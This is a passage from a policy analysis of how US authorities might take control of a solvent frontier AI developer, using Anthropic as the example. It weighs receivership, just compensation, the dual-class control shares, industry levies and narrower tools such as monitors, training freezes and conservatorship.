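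The power to cancel contracts is poorly suited to a solvent AI developer. When a Title II receiver cancels a lease, the owner of the property can claim the rent up to that point but no damages for the remaining years. One of Anthropic's equipment leases requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. An insolvent tenant probably would not have paid all its rent anyway, but if the tenant can pay, the rule moves money from the equipment's owner to the tenant's shareholders. Congress should leave the cancellation power out of a law for solvent companies.

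**Customers.** More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 30, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. A receiver could keep serving them without training anything new. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.3 billion of revenue, Tom's Hardware reports. The bridge company, the part of Title II that fits best, could take the customers and an older, safer model and leave the dangerous one locked away in the receivership. Engineers would first have to separate training from serving customers, because Anthropic runs both on one shared pool of computers.

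A long halt to training could bankrupt the company, though. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. The company is counting on growth to cover the difference. It would owe about 80 percent of its planned spending even if it didn't use the computers, according to an earlier Reuters estimate reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If a receiver stopped new models for several years, the company would still owe most of the money but lose much of the growth it needs to pay it.

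Nobody can force researchers to stay, and Title II gives them little reason to. It gives priority to only a small part of their unpaid wages and pays shareholders, including many AI researchers, last. Anthropic's valuation at its stock market listing included employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the receiver wiped out those holdings, rivals could hire the people who understood the dangerous model best. A rich developer could pay them to stay. Bonuses of $5 million each for 500 essential people would cost $2.5 billion, a small sum for a company with more than $100 billion in cash.

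### Who would do the FDIC's job

The FDIC has closed banks since the 1930s and stays in practice because small banks fail fairly often, but no American agency has ever taken over an AI laboratory.

Suppose a receiver needs ten technical posts at the developer's headquarters and ten at each of four cloud suppliers, all staffed around the clock. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people per post, each working 40 hours, so the 50 posts would need 210 people. That is about seven times the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before counting lawyers, accountants and managers. Many would need security clearances, and most people with the right skills already work for the developer or its competitors. Title II lets the FDIC hire outside firms, but an AI receiver who did the same might expose one developer's secrets to another's engineers.

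Congress would probably have to create a supervisor before a receiver. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regimes worked less well when they lacked institutional capacity, clear requirements, verification or enforcement. One of its options is a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department, which would review developers' security plans, inspect their premises and test their defenses by trying to break in, and could impose rising penalties and suspend operations.

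The institute's inspectors would learn what a receiver needs to know, although Mitch and colleagues do not propose that the institute take over companies. The FDIC can close a bank in a weekend partly because examiners have been reading that bank's books for years. An AI institute could require each developer to keep a current plan showing where its weights are, who holds the access keys and which systems engineers can switch off separately. With perhaps five to ten companies at the frontier, real seizures would be too rare to give the institute regular practice, so it would have to rehearse inside working laboratories, which would disrupt their research somewhat.

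A receiver would also have to govern the laboratory during a takeover. Controlling it for even a month would mean running a small version of a government program to build artificial general intelligence, and would require most of the safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes for such a program in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She wants Congress to give a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and a protected channel would carry dissent. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

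### What the owners would be owed

Title II can wipe out shareholders because a failed firm's shares are already worth little, so the government takes almost nothing from them. A solvent developer's shares may be worth more than a trillion dollars, and the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure that compensation by market value.

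The government could argue that it owes nothing for removing a danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees. That argument would be good if officials deleted one dangerous model, but it is much weaker if they also take the customers, the cash and the safe models. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had taken over a coal mine to prevent a wartime strike, and the Court made it pay for losses from running the mine.

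*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives Anthropic's target valuation for its initial public offering (IPO) that November as $1.4 trillion. Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* reports that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Mint puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion.

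A hypothetical developer of about that size has 14 billion shares trading at $100 each. It has $130 billion in cash and investments, $40 billion of ordinary debts and $900 billion of computing contracts. In a break-up, its equipment, patents and safe models would fetch $70 billion, and nobody would be allowed to buy the dangerous model.

| | Working business | Break-up, if suppliers re-let all the computers at full price | Break-up, if suppliers lose 20% of their contracts' value |
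|---|---|---|---|
| Money from assets | Not sold | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Creditors' claims | Paid as they fall due | $40 billion | $220 billion |
| Left for shareholders | $1.4 trillion | $160 billion | Nothing |
| Per share | $100 | $11.43 | $0 |

Title II's liquidation floor would guarantee shareholders only the break-up amount, which in the middle column is $160 billion, or $1.24 trillion below market value. The FDIC need not pay more than the break-up amount, so the receiver could apparently sell the developer as a working business for $1.4 trillion and owe shareholders at most $160 billion, which courts are unlikely to consider just compensation.

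The shareholders' floor also depends on a guess about the computer rental market. If suppliers lose a fifth of the value of their contracts, they can claim $180 billion in damages, and the floor falls to zero even though the company was paying all its bills when it was seized.

Market value depends heavily on the date. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25, 2026 and reached $122.18 eight days later, when the company was worth about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At the lower price it was worth about $985 billion, so officials could have saved about $645 billion by using the earlier date. Courts try to ignore price changes caused by the planned taking itself, but here they would have to determine how much of a fall came from investors' fear of a seizure and how much came from fear that the model was dangerous.

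### Whether the industry could pay

Title II's borrowing cap is far too low to cover this bill. If the hypothetical developer's books show $200 billion of assets, the receiver could borrow up to $20 billion in the first 30 days. That would easily cover running costs, but the developer could already pay those from its $130 billion in cash. The later limit, 90 percent of the assets' break-up value, would allow at most $180 billion.

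A receiver could argue for a higher borrowing cap by valuing the developer as a working business. That business is worth $1.44 trillion, including the $40 billion owed to creditors, and 90 percent of that would set the cap at about $1.3 trillion. But the Treasury could recover such a loan only by selling the business with its best model. If that sale were safe, returning the company to its owners would be safe too and would cost far less.

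Charging the rest of the industry works for banks because there are many of them and a typical shortfall is small next to their combined income. Suppose nine other frontier developers had to cover the $1.24 trillion gap over 60 months. Each would owe about $138 billion, or $27.6 billion a year. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Alphabet might be able to pay, but a levy of that size could ruin a smaller developer and force officials to consider another takeover. A competitor that owns shares in the seized developer, as Google does in Anthropic, would also collect compensation while paying the levy.

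Congress would have to pay the owners from general funds, or they would sue under the Tucker Act and taxpayers would owe whatever the court awarded. Either way, permanently seizing a valuable company would break the promise to spare taxpayers on which Congress built Title II.

### Taking control without taking the value

Porcaro thinks the government might avoid most of the cost. He starts with a company that has 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still choose the board.

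At Anthropic it would need only two shares. The Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elect a majority of the directors. The Class F share, held by a company the founders control, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Neither share has a claim to the company's economic value. Porcaro accepts that control is worth something, but he expects the price to be far below $1.4 trillion. The other shareholders would keep their shares and might find it hard to prove a loss. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors put the company's purpose ahead of profit, and its prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests.

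Porcaro acknowledges that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and a court might distrust such a novel method. A President who acted without Congress would also face the objection that he lacked the authority. Porcaro concedes, too, that minority shareholders have a better claim if the government shuts a company down than if it runs the business much as before.

That last concession greatly weakens the idea as a safety measure. A government that wanted influence over a profitable company could leave the business alone and keep the discount, but that would do little about the danger. Stopping training or locking away the best model would destroy much of the shares' value, and the shareholders could then demand compensation for the loss.

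The Class F share may not last either. If fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the share for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Founders who resigned in protest might therefore end the government's voting majority in about 18 months, unless the government changed the rule first. The government would still hold the Class T share. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so staff whose shares the government would not have taken hold some of the power over the board. Owning the two shares also would not secure anything quickly, because a new board's power to dismiss the chief executive would not stop a file that is already leaving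 the network.

The discount would be smaller at other companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls 61 percent of the votes through about 13 percent of the stock, so taking his shares would mean paying for that 13 percent. Senator Sanders's plan would instead give the public a 50 percent stake, with voting shares and equal representation on the companies' boards, according to PYMNTS. For the hypothetical developer, that stake would be $700 billion of shares, and the plan would raise the question of compensation for the full amount.

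### Tools short of a receiver

Officials can reduce the compensation owed to a developer's owners by taking less of the business, because owners who keep more of it have a weaker claim to payment.

| Tool | When it would be enough | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor inside the company | Managers are honest, but officials cannot tell what the models are doing | Managers hide evidence or ignore warnings |
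| A freeze on one model or training run | The danger comes from one system that the company can switch off | The company has lost control of the system or disobeys |
| Government custody of the weights | Security is poor, and customers can manage without the model | Many customers use the model every day, so copies must stay in service |
| A temporary conservator, who runs the company and then returns it | Managers have defied an order, or a hostile insider controls key systems | The company cannot pay its debts |
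| A receiver | The company is insolvent, or no safe business remains | The company is solvent and others can repair it |

A monitor would cost the least and have the most to do in ordinary times. Thezvi notes that Anthropic has already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But a monitor can only report findings, so the law must also give an official the power to act on them.

Freezing one training run would address many of the dangers a seizure law might list. Developers already delay runs voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, an investor news page. Anthropic's shares opened higher that day. A compulsory delay would alarm investors more, but the episode suggests that a developer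 can pause one run for several weeks without serious harm to its business. Courts also rarely require compensation when the government restricts one use of property and leaves the owner its other uses.

A conservator is the closest substitute for a receiver, with the same control over systems and staff but a duty to preserve the company. The owners would still have a claim for compensation. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), which arose from the Army's takeover of an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner could seek payment for lost customers as well as rent. Suppose a conservator runs the hypothetical developer for 90 days on its owners' behalf, and the loss of customers and staff reduces its value by 5 percent. The owners might claim $70 billion, a twentieth of what it would cost the government to keep the company.

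The government loses that saving if the conservatorship never ends. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship 15 years after the government took control of them. A statute for AI developers could end the conservator's powers after 90 days unless a judge found that the danger continued. If only one model remained dangerous by then, the conservator could return the company and keep that model's weights. The government would then owe the owners for those weights at most.
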